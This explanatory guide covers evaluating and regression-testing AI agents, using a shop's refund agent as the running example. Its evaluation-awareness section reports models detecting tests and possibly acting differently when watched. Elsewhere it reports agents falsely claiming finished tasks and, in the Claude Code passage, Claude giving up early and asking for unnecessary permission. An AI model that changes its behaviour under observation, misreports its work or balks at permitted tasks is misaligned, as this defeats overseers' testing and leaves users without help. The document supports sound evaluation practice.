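Outside auditors and teams without their own traffic can start from public data. WildChat contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and users who got free access and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time.

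Some forecasts can be far off even when the average error is small. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. On one measure, errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

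WildChat could therefore help the shop compare the general conversational behavior of two models. It would be a poor test of how they handle refunds, because refunds depend on orders, policies and tool calls that the public conversations don't contain.

### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real messages also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use to measure evaluation awareness, the ability to tell the two apart. Each model had between a 76% and 89% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

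This matters if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model might follow the rules because it expects to be graded, or break them because it assumes nothing in a simulation has consequences.

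*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways to measure awareness. Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or look for cases where it raises the possibility unasked. Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2:

| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning |
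|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% |

The model mostly identified the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. In the real conversations it misclassified as tests, the user was often trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

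The table shows the easiest case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When a team switches models, the earlier replies come from a different model. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the original model continued to influence the ratings throughout.

The Astra replay also calls for caution because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% figure because several models produced the original sessions. It also found almost identical rates of reasoning about oversight in real and replayed traffic. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion is therefore less likely to explain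 Astra's better result, but a model can detect a test without its reasoning showing it.

Other developers now compare their tests with live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The rates were similar for most of the evaluations. The shop could make the same comparison and remove obvious clues from its scenarios, such as a customer named Test User or an order numbered 12345.

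### What a past conversation can't show

A replay can't show how a customer would have responded to a different reply. Suppose the old model asked a customer for a photo of a cracked kettle and the customer sent one, but the new model offers a refund immediately. The customer's next recorded message, "Here's the photo", no longer makes sense, so the team has to discard it and judge the new reply alone. The team won't learn whether the customer would have been satisfied, or whether dishonest customers would have noticed that the shop had stopped asking for photos.

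Another language model could play the customer. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result may not apply to refunds, where a mistake in one reply can lead to a wrong payment two messages later. To test such cases, the shop needs complete scenarios with a simulated customer and a database, and should treat the simulated customer's satisfaction as weak evidence.

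The earlier part of the conversation also comes from the old model. If that model always asked for the order number first, the replay won't show whether the new model would ask for it. To test how the new model opens a conversation, the team should include plenty of conversations cut off after the customer's first message.

Past traffic may also differ from future traffic. In January, many of the shop's customers will return kettles they received as gifts, and they won't have the order number. A sample from October will contain few of these conversations. In OpenAI's data, misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although changes to prompts may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but for a seasonal business, last January's may be more useful.

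### Choosing scenarios for a fixed suite

The shop needs both a fresh random sample and a fixed suite. The sample shows how the agent would handle an ordinary week. The suite can include rare, expensive cases and lets the team compare results on the same scenarios after every change.

For the fixed suite, Anthropic recommends starting with the checks developers already do by hand, then adding failures from the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing those that hurt users most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. After a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in use.

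A complaint needs editing before it can serve as a scenario. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict. "The customer wants compensation for a late delivery" fails this standard unless the shop's policy sets an amount. Each scenario also needs a reference solution, an answer known to pass every grader, to show that it can be passed. Anthropic gives the example of METR, a research organization that found faulty tasks in one of its own benchmarks. The instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions got worse marks.

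A refund suite needs cases the agent should refuse as well as cases it should approve, and tests of other behaviors need the same mix. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. For the refund agent, the most useful pairs fall on either side of a rule's limit. For example, one customer returns a kettle after 29 days and another after 31, or one asks for the $38 the kettle cost and another asks for $48. If a prompt edit makes the agent more generous or stricter overall, it should fail one case in a pair.

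Language models can write scenarios quickly, but they may treat the agent's current mistakes as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined this problem in conventional software. When a code change contained a fault, the generated tests required the faulty behavior in 8.4% to 16.9% of cases. Between 83% and 91% of those faults survived to the end of the project history that the researchers studied. The shop would run the same risk if it used the old model's replies as the expected results. If the old agent never refunded the delivery charge, a new agent that correctly refunded it would fail the test. A person should approve the expected result of each scenario before it can block a change.

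### Freezing, revising and retiring scenarios

If the scenarios change along with the agent, the team can't tell which change affected the score. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core tasks and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the team changes the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, or makes a major update to the documents the system consults. The comparison flags broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but not harmless changes in wording.

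A frozen suite still needs new versions from time to time, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Suppose the old refund agent scored 98% on version 1, and a new agent scores 94% on version 2, which adds ten harder scenarios. When the team runs the old agent on version 2, it gets 91%, so the drop from 98% to 94% doesn't indicate a regression. OpenAI's policies, graders and data also change between releases, so it reports earlier models' results again in each system card and advises against comparing new results with those in older cards.

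Some scenarios have to go. *An Exploration of Agentic Information Fusion for Test Maintenance Prediction* (2026) describes test maintenance as adding new tests and adapting or removing obsolete ones. In the shop's suite, there are three common reasons to act:

- **The rules have changed.** If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the 29-day scenario should now expect a refusal. The team should update it and record why.
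- **The scenario is broken.** Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails every one of many trials, the usual cause is a faulty task. The team should read the transcripts, then repair the scenario or remove it.
- **The scenario is saturated**, meaning that every recent agent passes. It can no longer measure improvement.

A regression scenario is supposed to pass every time, so saturation alone is a weak reason to delete it. OpenAI dropped two older sets of tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to take control of an agent, because recent models saturated them. That makes sense for measuring progress, but a later model could lose the ability to resist these attacks. OpenAI still retests its models against old jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If the suite becomes too expensive, the shop can run its easiest scenarios weekly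 instead of after every change, but it should keep any that guard against a serious loss.

### Tuning an agent to its own tests

Developers who see the same 50 scenarios every day will start tailoring prompts to them. Suppose the agent keeps failing the gift-card scenario, and someone adds the sentence "If an order was paid with a $20 gift card, refund $20 to the card." The scenario now passes, but a customer who used a $25 card gets the wrong refund. The developer may not have meant to cheat, and fifty small edits, each kept because it raised the score, can have the same effect.

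Hiding some scenarios from developers helps to reveal overfitting to the tests. The shop could write 70 scenarios, use 50 for daily work and reserve 20 for release decisions. If the agent passes 98% of trials on the visible set and 85% on the hidden one, and the two sets were equally hard to begin with, the team has probably tuned the agent to its tests. OpenAI did something similar when it tested resistance to jailbreaks. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also wrote some of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended.

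A hidden scenario is no longer hidden once a developer uses it to fix the agent, so the team should move it to the visible set and write a replacement. Public benchmarks have a related problem called contamination, where a model has seen the answers during training. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

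Each month, the shop can replay a sample of new customer messages that no developer has used to adjust the prompt. If the fixed suite's pass rate stays at 98% while failures in those samples rise from 0.3% to 1%, the suite no longer covers what customers are asking for, and the failed replies show which scenarios to add.

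## Deciding whether a change made the agent worse

Suppose the shop shortens the refund agent's prompt. The agent passed 45 of 50 trials on its hardest scenarios before the edit and 42 of 50 after it. The edit may have made the agent worse, or the drop may be due to chance. The team has to let the change through, block it or run more trials.

### Why a gate can't require every test to pass

A gate that requires a perfect score blocks most harmless changes, as with the shop's 50 scenarios. A higher pass rate per scenario doesn't help if the suite grows too. If 100 independent scenarios each pass 99% of the time, the chance that all of them pass in one run is only about 37%.

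Adding graders makes the problem worse. In MLflow, a result passes only if every scorer passes on every row, so a suite of 50 scenarios with two scorers contains 100 checks. If each check passes 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole suite passes is again 37%.

*Gates and verdicts*, from the documentation of Mastra, a framework for building agents, separates strict checks, called gates, from more lenient ones, called scorers. Every gate must score 1.0, while a scorer can have a lower threshold, such as 0.7. This helps only if the gates cover behavior that never varies. One gate in Mastra's example requires a weather agent to call its weather tool. The model chooses whether to call it, so an unchanged agent could occasionally fail this gate.

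### Defining a regression

An agent has regressed when its probability of success falls by more than a margin the team chose in advance. If p_old and p_new are the old and new versions' success probabilities and δ is the margin, this means p_new < p_old − δ. The shop sets δ at 10 percentage points for its hardest scenarios.

The team can only estimate the two probabilities from trials, and sometimes it has too few trials to decide. *AgentAssay* therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. One simple way to reach a verdict is to calculate a confidence interval for the fall, meaning the range of true values that fit the results reasonably well:

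(p_old − p_new) ± 1.645 × √( p_old(1 − p_old)/n_old + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new )

Here the p's are observed pass rates and the n's are numbers of trials. The factor 1.645 leaves about a 5% chance of error at each end of the interval. The verdict depends on where the interval lies:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is below the margin, so a fall that large is unlikely.
- **Fail:** the interval reaches the margin and excludes zero, so the agent is probably worse and the loss may be too large.
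- **Inconclusive:** the interval contains both zero and the margin.

| Old version | New version | Interval for the fall, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 | −5 to 17 | Inconclusive |
| 193 of 214 | 189 of 214 | −3 to 7 | Pass |
| 193 of 214 | 172 of 214 | 4 to 15 | Fail |

The shop's first 50 trials fit both a small improvement and a serious loss. It needs more data.

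AgentAssay's own rule fails a change only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. The second condition has a sensible aim, because even a trivial loss becomes significant with enough trials, but it weakens the rule. When the true fall equals the margin, the observed fall is smaller than the margin about half the time. The rule would then miss about half of the regressions that the team planned its trials to catch, although AgentAssay claims to detect 90% of them.

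### Checking against a fixed minimum

Sometimes a team wants to know whether an agent meets a minimum pass rate, whatever the old version did. The simple interval above works badly for this when the pass rate is near 100%. If all 20 trials pass, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

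For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 85% and observes 90%. With 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which is inconclusive because it includes 85%. With 100 trials, it still starts at 83%. The lower end reaches 85% only at about 200 trials.

GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* advises teams to decide, before testing an agent, what evidence would justify giving it a job. Small pilots rarely provide much evidence. By GitLab's calculation, an agent that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%. If it succeeds in 18 of 20, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

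### How many trials a team needs

A gate can wrongly block a harmless change or miss a regression. The team chooses an acceptable rate for each error, then calculates how many trials it needs. Suppose the shop wants to catch a fall from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of blocking a harmless change and wants a 90% chance of catching the fall, known as 90% power.

If thousands of earlier runs have already established the old rate, the team needs to test only the new version:

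n = ( (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1 )² ≈ 101

If it has to measure both versions, both estimates contain random error, and the requirement for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

That makes 428 trials in total. The same formula shows what smaller tests can detect:

| Trials per version | Fall from 90% that the test catches nine times in ten |
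|---|---|
| 20 | To about 52% |
| 50 | To about 67% |
| 100 | To about 75% |
| 214 | To 80% |
| 745 | To 85% |

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent often have large effects, and says mature agents may need more. The table supports both points. In separate guidance for teams that use Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks for gating changes to the agent's configuration. Running that many tasks once each would catch only severe damage. The shop can get about 200 trials by running each of its 50 scenarios four times.

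However, repeated trials don't replace varied scenarios, because they only measure how reliably the agent handles those 50 cases, not how it handles types of claims the suite omits.

Testing each scenario separately would take far more trials. With 50 separate tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless change has a 92% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. AgentAssay corrects for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of seeing a fall this large if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next below 0.05/49, and so on. At the 0.001 level, catching a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 478 trials per version for every scenario, or 47,800 in all. It makes more sense to test the suite as a whole, or a few large categories.

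These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and that nothing else changes between them. AgentAssay warns that a provider may cache answers or update a model partway through a test. The grader can also drift. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that model judges' scores on identical tests moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. The shop should therefore run the old and new versions on the same day, in random order, with the same judge.

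### Repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

Two similar-looking measures describe what happens over several attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, then:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed: p^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its pass^k is about 42% and its pass@k is about 98%. Over ten, pass^k falls below 6% and pass@k rises to almost 100%.

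Pass@k suits a tool that drafts three replies for a member of staff to choose from, but not the refund agent, because a correct payment to one customer doesn't make up for a wrong payment to another. If ten customers a day ask for split refunds, a fall in the success rate from 98% to 95% cuts the chance that all ten get the right refund from 82% to 60%.

Teams can end up using pass@k without meaning to, because many test systems rerun a failed test up to two more times and accept any success. Under that policy, an agent whose success rate fell from 98% to 75% would still pass 98% of the time.

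### Comparing the same scenarios before and after

Some scenarios are much harder than others, and this variation can obscure the effect of a change. A paired comparison removes it by matching each scenario's result under the old version with its result under the new one. Suppose the shop runs both versions once on each of 200 difficult claims:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
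| **Old version passes** | 140 | 18 |
| **Old version fails** | 6 | 36 |

The pass rate fell from 79% to 73%. An ordinary comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is too high to block the change at the 5% level.

McNemar's test uses only the 24 claims whose result changed. If the edit made no difference, each of them was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of getting 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is about 1.1%, so the paired test detects a regression that the ordinary one misses. For larger samples, software often uses the approximation (b − c)²/(b + c), which equals 6 here, where b and c are the numbers of results that changed in each direction.

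A count of changed results means little by itself. Many results can change when the agent is no worse, as WatchPoint's two identical runs showed, so the test checks whether they change mostly in one direction. Pairing helps little in a suite where every scenario passes about 98% of the time, because the scenarios hardly differ in difficulty. If the team runs each scenario several times, it should calculate one difference in pass rate per scenario and build the interval from those differences, because repeated trials of one scenario are not separate pairs.

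NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes a tool for approving new versions of AI models. The tool uses McNemar's test to investigate a drop in score, but it decides on release using a fixed tolerance, because a real drop may be too small to matter. In the example policy, the tolerance is 1 percentage point for critical tests and 1.5 for supporting ones, while advisory tests never block a release. The tool also blocks a release if a required test did not run, so a crashed test can't count as a pass.

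Those tolerances are too tight for a small agent suite. If the shop runs 50 scenarios once each, one unlucky result moves the score by 2 points and breaches both limits. NVIDIA's gate can return an inconclusive verdict, but ten paired results are enough to avoid one. Reliably catching a fall from 98% to 97% takes about 4,170 trials per version.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If a team keeps adding trials to an inconclusive test and checks after each batch whether the result is significant at the 5% level, it will get false alarms more than 5% of the time, because each check gives noise another chance to look significant. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows a check after every trial without this problem.

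The test keeps a running score that compares two hypotheses. For the shop, these are a success rate of 90% (no regression) and 80% (a regression):

- Each pass adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.693.
- The change fails if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89.
- The change passes if the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

The limits come from the same 5% and 10% error rates as before. An agent that succeeds every time passes after 20 trials. If it fails once, it needs 26, because one failure cancels about six successes. Five failures in a row block the change.

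The test takes about 54 trials on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 101 a fixed test needs. (AgentAssay's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, but its own formulas give 54 in both cases.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average rises to around 80 trials, and some tests run much longer. The team therefore needs to limit the number of trials and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches that limit. It also needs to know the old rate well, because the test assumes that rate is 90%.

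AgentAssay recommends a limit of 30 trials per scenario and optimistically describes this as adequate for detecting falls of at least 15 percentage points. A fixed test of that size, with at most a 5% false alarm rate, catches a fall from 90% to 75% only about 65% of the time.

The paper, published in March 2026, reports 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. One experiment, with four of the models, compared a fixed test of 100 trials with the SPRT. The SPRT needed exactly 22 trials every time, 78% fewer, because the agents never failed a trial and each test therefore passed in the fewest trials possible. For an agent that fails occasionally, the reduction would be closer to half.

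### Behavioral fingerprints

A pass or fail verdict leaves out most of what happened in a trial. AgentAssay proposes keeping more of it as a behavioral fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers calculated from the transcript. The numbers cover which tools the agent used and how often, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors, and what the trial cost.

A statistical test called Hotelling's T² then compares the average fingerprints of two versions:

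T² = (n_old × n_new)/(n_old + n_new) × dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference between the two averages, and S describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The same difference therefore raises T² more in a feature that is usually stable. Suppose we measure only tool calls, and the refund agent normally makes 3 per run, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the new version makes 4. With 20 runs of each version, T² is 10 × (1/0.5)², or 40, far above the threshold of about 4.1 for a significant change.

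In AgentAssay's experiment, fingerprints detected changes in behavior 86% of the time with about 20 trials, while pass/fail testing detected none. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no loss of quality for pass/fail testing to find. The 86% is also hard to interpret because the experiment included no deliberate regressions, and if a fingerprint test flags a difference between runs of an unchanged agent, that is a false alarm. According to the paper, experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

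A more serious objection is that behavior can change without getting worse. If the extra tool call is a new check for earlier refunds, the fingerprint changes sharply even though the agent has improved. An agent can also get worse while its fingerprint barely changes. If it starts refunding $48 for a $38 kettle, it may still call the same tools, take the same number of steps and write a reply of the same length.

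A changed fingerprint alone shouldn't block a release, but fingerprints are still useful for choosing which transcripts to read. If the pass rate holds steady but the number of tool calls doubles, someone should find out why, since the agent may have become slower and more expensive.

### A worked example from Snowflake

Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations* shows how much an average can hide. Snowflake, which sells data and AI software, builds a gate for an agent at Northbank, a fictional British lender. All the data is synthetic, so the guide is a vendor's demonstration, not evidence from a working bank. But it reports how much the results varied when nothing had changed, which many guides leave out.

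The suite has 40 questions, with traps modeled on how lending data goes wrong. For example, the loan records contain 310 duplicate applications, and the agent can find both the current credit policy and a superseded one. Snowflake calculated the expected answers directly from the data instead of asking the agent. The suite also includes questions the agent should refuse, such as a request to forecast interest rates, for which any tool call counts as a mistake.

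Average scores moved by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 between identical runs, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions. A gate that blocked any change in tool calls would therefore have blocked an unchanged agent.

Ignoring tool calls altogether would also be a mistake, because the first version of the agent answered 8 of the 40 questions correctly by the wrong route. Northbank's old policy required a credit score of 620, and its new one requires 640. An agent that reads the old policy will correctly accept an applicant with a score of 700 but wrongly accept one with 630. Anthropic's advice to grade results instead of routes works best when the test suite includes both applicants.

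Snowflake then gave the agent more detailed instructions, which fixed four targeted failures but broke document retrieval in two categories of question. Average answer correctness changed by only 0.024, less than the largest difference between identical runs, so a gate based on that average alone would have missed the retrieval failures.

### Setting thresholds from measured variation

The shop can measure its own noise before choosing a threshold. Suppose it runs the unchanged agent ten times on the full suite of 50 scenarios, with four trials each. The ten scores average 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.82 points. To compare one new run with that average, the team multiplies three numbers:

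0.82 × √(1 + 1/10) × 1.83 ≈ 1.6 points

The square root allows for the error in the average. The factor 1.83, from Student's t distribution, gives a 5% false alarm rate when the standard deviation comes from only ten runs. The resulting threshold is 96.4%, so the gate flags any run with fewer than 193 passes out of 200. It would catch a fall to 95% about 79% of the time. A team that makes ten harmless changes a week should expect a false alarm about every two weeks and could settle each one with a second, larger run.

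Other teams' thresholds can be a poor fit. Microsoft's evaluation guide suggests blocking an agent that scores below 95% on safety and compliance, and continuing to work on one that scores below 80% on core business tasks. Setting a separate threshold for each category is a good idea, but a fixed minimum can't detect a drop that stays above it. The refund agent could fall from 98% to 82% on core tasks and still pass. Microsoft also expects reruns to vary by less than 5% before a team stops fixing problems. If that means 5 percentage points, two runs of a 50-trial suite with a true pass rate of 90% would differ by more than that about 40% of the time by chance alone.

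Some failures should block a release even if they happen once. GitLab points out that a 90% success rate is weak evidence if the other 10% includes unauthorized changes, and it treats such controls as hard gates that savings elsewhere cannot offset. A breach of the refund limit is one of these failures. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so its normal failure rate is zero and a single breach shows that something is broken.

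For the shop, a reasonable policy might look like this:

| Category | Rule | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price paid | Block after one failure | Every trial in the suite |
| The customer receives the right amount | Catch a fall from 98% to 95% | About 640 |
| The reply explains the decision clearly | Catch a fall from 90% to 80% | About 214 |

The last two trial counts assume a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power for each category. Both categories can use the same trials, with code grading the amount and a judge grading the reply. The judge's mistakes also affect the measured pass rate, so the team has to check the judge's accuracy separately.

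### What the trials cost

The cost of a test depends mostly on how much work the agent does in each trial. AgentAssay estimates that a complex run costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In its own experiments, 100 trials cost an average of 29 cents, because the tasks were very short. Snowflake's full run of 40 questions costs about $12, or 30 cents a question, so running it ten times to measure how much the results vary would cost about $120.

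The team should compare this expense with the cost of missing a regression. If the shop handles 40,000 messages a month, a fall from 98% to 95% causes 1,200 extra failures, which cost $2,400 a month at $2 of staff time each. Running 640 trials on each version at 5 cents a trial costs $64. For a coding agent at $5 a trial, the same test would cost $6,400, so the team might accept a wider margin.

There are several ways to reduce the bill:

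- **Reuse old results.** With stored trials of the old version, the team needs to run only the new one. This saves half the cost, but the comparison is unsound if the provider has updated the model or the judge since then.
- **Run expensive graders less often.** In Snowflake's example, one metric accounts for 65% of the spending on judges. A team could reserve such a metric for major releases.
- **Use two stages.** AgentAssay suggests a cheap sequential test for everyday changes and a larger fixed test before a release, much like Fowler's two-stage build.
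- **Test on a cheaper model.** AgentAssay calculates that a cheap stand-in for most trials, combined with its other savings, could cut a $750 check to $11.10. That figure is hypothetical, and a stand-in can't reveal a fault that occurs only in the model customers use.

AgentAssay's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analyzing stored transcripts without running the agent at all. This works for some checks, such as whether past runs broke a rule. Stored transcripts can't show whether a new prompt made the agent worse, because no transcripts of the new version exist until someone runs it. AgentAssay acknowledges this limit.

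## Removing one layer or instruction at a time

A gate can show that a new version of the refund agent fails more often, but not which part caused the extra failures or which safeguard would have stopped them. To find out, teams use ablation, which means disabling or overriding one component, rerunning the same scenarios and comparing the results. The component can be a whole control layer, such as the input filter, or a single line of a prompt.

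### Three designs

Suppose the shop's refund tool already has a code check that refuses any amount above the price paid, and the shop adds a second safeguard, a model that reviews each refund request before payment. The team collects 100 recorded requests for refunds that the shop doesn't owe. In 90 of them the amount is too high, and each layer catches all 90. The other 10 are late claims for exactly the price paid, and neither layer checks whether a claim is late.

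The team can measure the two layers in three ways:

- **Remove one:** start with the complete system and switch off one layer at a time. Researchers also call this leave-one-out.
- **Add one:** start with no layers and switch on one at a time.
- **Run every combination:** with k layers, this full factorial design has 2^k combinations, so two layers need four.

| Code check | Reviewer | Bad refunds stopped |
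|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | 90 |
| Off | On | 90 |
| On | On | 90 |

Removing either layer alone loses nothing, so a remove-one test credits each with zero. A team that deleted both because of this result would lose all 90. An add-one test credits each layer with 90, for a total of 180, although the system stops only 90. Only the full table shows that the layers duplicate each other.

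Even then, the team may want to keep both. If a faulty update disables the code check for a day, the reviewer will still stop the 90 oversized refunds. A zero in a remove-one test means that the other layers make up for the missing one on these scenarios, as long as they are working.

### Averaging over every order

A layer's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the team could switch the layers on. If the code check goes first, it stops 90 refunds and the reviewer adds nothing. If the reviewer goes first, the credits are reversed. Each layer therefore gets credit for 45 refunds, which adds up to the 90 they stop together. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 work by Shapley, who introduced it as the only fair way to divide the gains from cooperation.

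For larger systems, the formula is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the credit for layer i, S runs over every subset of the other layers, |S| is the number of layers in S, and v(S) is the number of bad actions stopped when only the layers in S are on.

But the average doesn't show whether layers depend on each other. Suppose one layer only marks suspicious refunds and another only blocks marked ones. Together they stop 90 refunds, but neither stops any alone.

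| Method | Credit to each of two duplicates | Credit to each of two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 0 | 90 |
| Add one | 90 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 45 |

Duplicates and partners have the same Shapley values, even though removing one duplicate does no immediate harm and removing either partner does. The team should therefore keep the table of combinations alongside the averages.

Experiments show an advantage for methods based on game theory over remove-one tests. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a workflow with three roles. Removing one role at a time gave them credits of 0, 8 and 0, while a method based on game theory gave them 3, 11 and 0. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps in agents' written instructions by several methods, then deleted the top-ranked steps. Performance fell fastest when the steps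 were ranked by Shapley value.

The main drawback is the number of trials required, since ten layers have 1,024 combinations and each needs enough trials to give a reliable score. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reduces this number by testing a random sample of combinations to estimate the value of each of an agent's tools. Randomness in the agent is another problem. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees can fail when a model gives different answers to the same input. For example, the credits may no longer add up to the total if a team reruns a combination and gets a new score. Reusing one stored score per combination restores the sum, but each score is still noisy.

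### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Dates live | Change | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Quicker responses, but users found Claude less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
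| March 26 to April 10 | Delete old reasoning when a user resumes a session after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | Limit text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needs more | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

As Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted, the faults were in the harness and not in the models.

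The first two changes were live together for 12 days. Each of the three affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The reasons differ for each change. Anthropic's tests did show that lowering the reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this worthwhile, but many users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company eventually restored the old default.

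The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also explains complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because the repeated deletions stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text.

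The length limit went through several weeks of internal testing, and the evaluations Anthropic had chosen showed no regression.

At least one customer had measured a decline before Anthropic explained it. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions. Cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Anthropic replied that the update changed only the display, and its later report lists other causes. Laurenzo could detect the decline from the logs, but the timing alone wasn't enough to identify its cause.

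### What ablation could have caught

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit in its next release.

A drop on one evaluation is weaker evidence than it seems, because testing many lines separately raises the risk of false alarms, just as it does with scenarios. Anthropic doesn't say how many comparisons it made or how much the score normally varies. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one instruction was an easy precaution. Firmer evidence would take a lot of testing, since reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% requires about 3,200 trials per version for a single line.

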